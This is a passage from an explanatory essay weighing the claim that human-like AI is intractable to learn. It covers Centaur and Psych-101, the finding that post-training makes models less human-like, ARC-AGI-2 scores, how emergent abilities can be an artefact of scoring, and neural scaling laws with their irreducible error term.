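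Such failures don't show whether human behaviour is intractable to learn. Any imperfect copy fails a sufficiently strict test, and Centaur learned from only 160 kinds of experiment. The theorem is supposed to show the stronger claim that no feasible amount of data and computing can close the gap. To test that, researchers would have to apply the same strict tests to a series of better systems. In a small example of this, Oh and Gobet found that larger models predicted people's choices on the eighteen new experiments better than smaller ones did, with no sign of the improvement levelling off at 14 billion parameters.

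The systems most people use may instead be getting worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz et al., 2026) compared many language models on Psych-201, which is 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. It found that *post-training*, the stage that turns a model into a useful assistant, consistently made models worse at predicting people. A simple explanation, unrelated to intractability, is that the most useful answer can differ from the one a person would give. If 40% of people get a trick question wrong, an assistant that always answers correctly is more useful, but it assigns almost no probability to those people's answers.

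An accurate predictor of human behaviour would show that the behaviour was learnable, even if it explained nothing. Some critics say that even a perfect predictor would leave the main question of psychology unanswered, because predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur, notes that Binz and colleagues originally called the model the first true unified model of human cognition, then toned down the claim when they published. Van Rooij and Guest likewise complain that AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of the mind. This is a reasonable warning to psychologists, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can learn to behave as people do.

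### Human-level performance

Companies mostly want systems that perform tasks as well as people do, whether or not the systems behave like people. ARC-AGI-2 measures this kind of performance. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

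In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues warned against assuming that AI systems would keep improving until they reached human level, because "the performance cannot scale up". That was wrong as a forecast about this test. If OpenAI's figure is accurate, its models went from scoring far below the average person to scoring far above in sixteen months.

High scores on these puzzles do not affect the theorem. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, so describing one takes no more than about 3,000 bits. A high score shows that models can handle puzzles of this size, but not how the difficulty grows when situations become much larger. The puzzles also share a narrow format, and van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may do well on clearly bounded tasks.

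The score also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra thinks like a person. A system that behaved like the average test-taker would score about 60%, not 95%, and would fail the puzzles that people find hard. More computing power can make up for a lack of insight. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the previous, easier version of the test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

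Developers also train such models with rewards for correct answers, which requires no data on human behavior. A model can therefore reach human level on a task without solving AI-by-Learning, just as evolution produced human intelligence without solving it. This is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' claim about human-level AI, because their formal problem covers only systems that learn to imitate people.

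### What steady improvement suggests

Van Rooij and colleagues give another reason to distrust apparent progress. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models often result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right half the time. It then gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 99% per digit, it does so 90% of the time. Someone who counts only complete answers sees a sudden new ability, although the model's accuracy per digit has made a real but gradual improvement.

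Prediction of text improves in a similarly gradual way. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that their average error per token closely followed the formula

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / T^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens in the training text, and E, A and B are constants. Neural scaling laws like this one suggest that text has favourable structure. Unlike with a long parity, every increase in size or data brings some improvement, as one would expect if text contains many regularities of different difficulty that a network can pick up one after another.

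Under this formula, halving the last term takes about twelve times as much text, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much. This growth is polynomial, so a complexity theorist would call it efficient. But Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, and 3,700 times that is about 67,000 trillion, far more than the internet holds.

More text and larger models can't reduce the error below E in this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the same data, fitted the formula again and got 1.82, or a perplexity of 6.2. E includes everything that models of this type would fail to predict at any size, though researchers often describe it as the randomness of text itself. Some of it may be real chance, some may depend on facts the text doesn't mention, such as what the writer had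 for lunch, and some could be structure that no feasible learner can find.

Suppose people's brains used a shared secret key to choose between equally good words, and one word in fifty were such a choice between two synonyms. Having to guess would add ln(2)/50, or about 0.014, to a model's average error per word. The error would still fall smoothly as models grew, and the extra 0.014 would be part of E. The two published estimates of E differ by about nine times that amount, so nobody would notice the addition. The formula also describes an average over all text, which can keep falling while a model remains bad at rare situations.

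When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the amount of data from Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, used to train their largest model, its error fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The improvement may be slowing because the remaining variation in people's choices is random, but Oh and Gobet acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain structure that their training method can't extract. Psych-101 also doesn't link a participant's results across experiments, so a model can't use someone's performance on a memory test to predict how they will gamble. Oh and Gobet recommend collecting data from people who take part in many experiments. If such data made the remaining choices easier to predict, some of the variation that now looks random would be due to missing information about the person.
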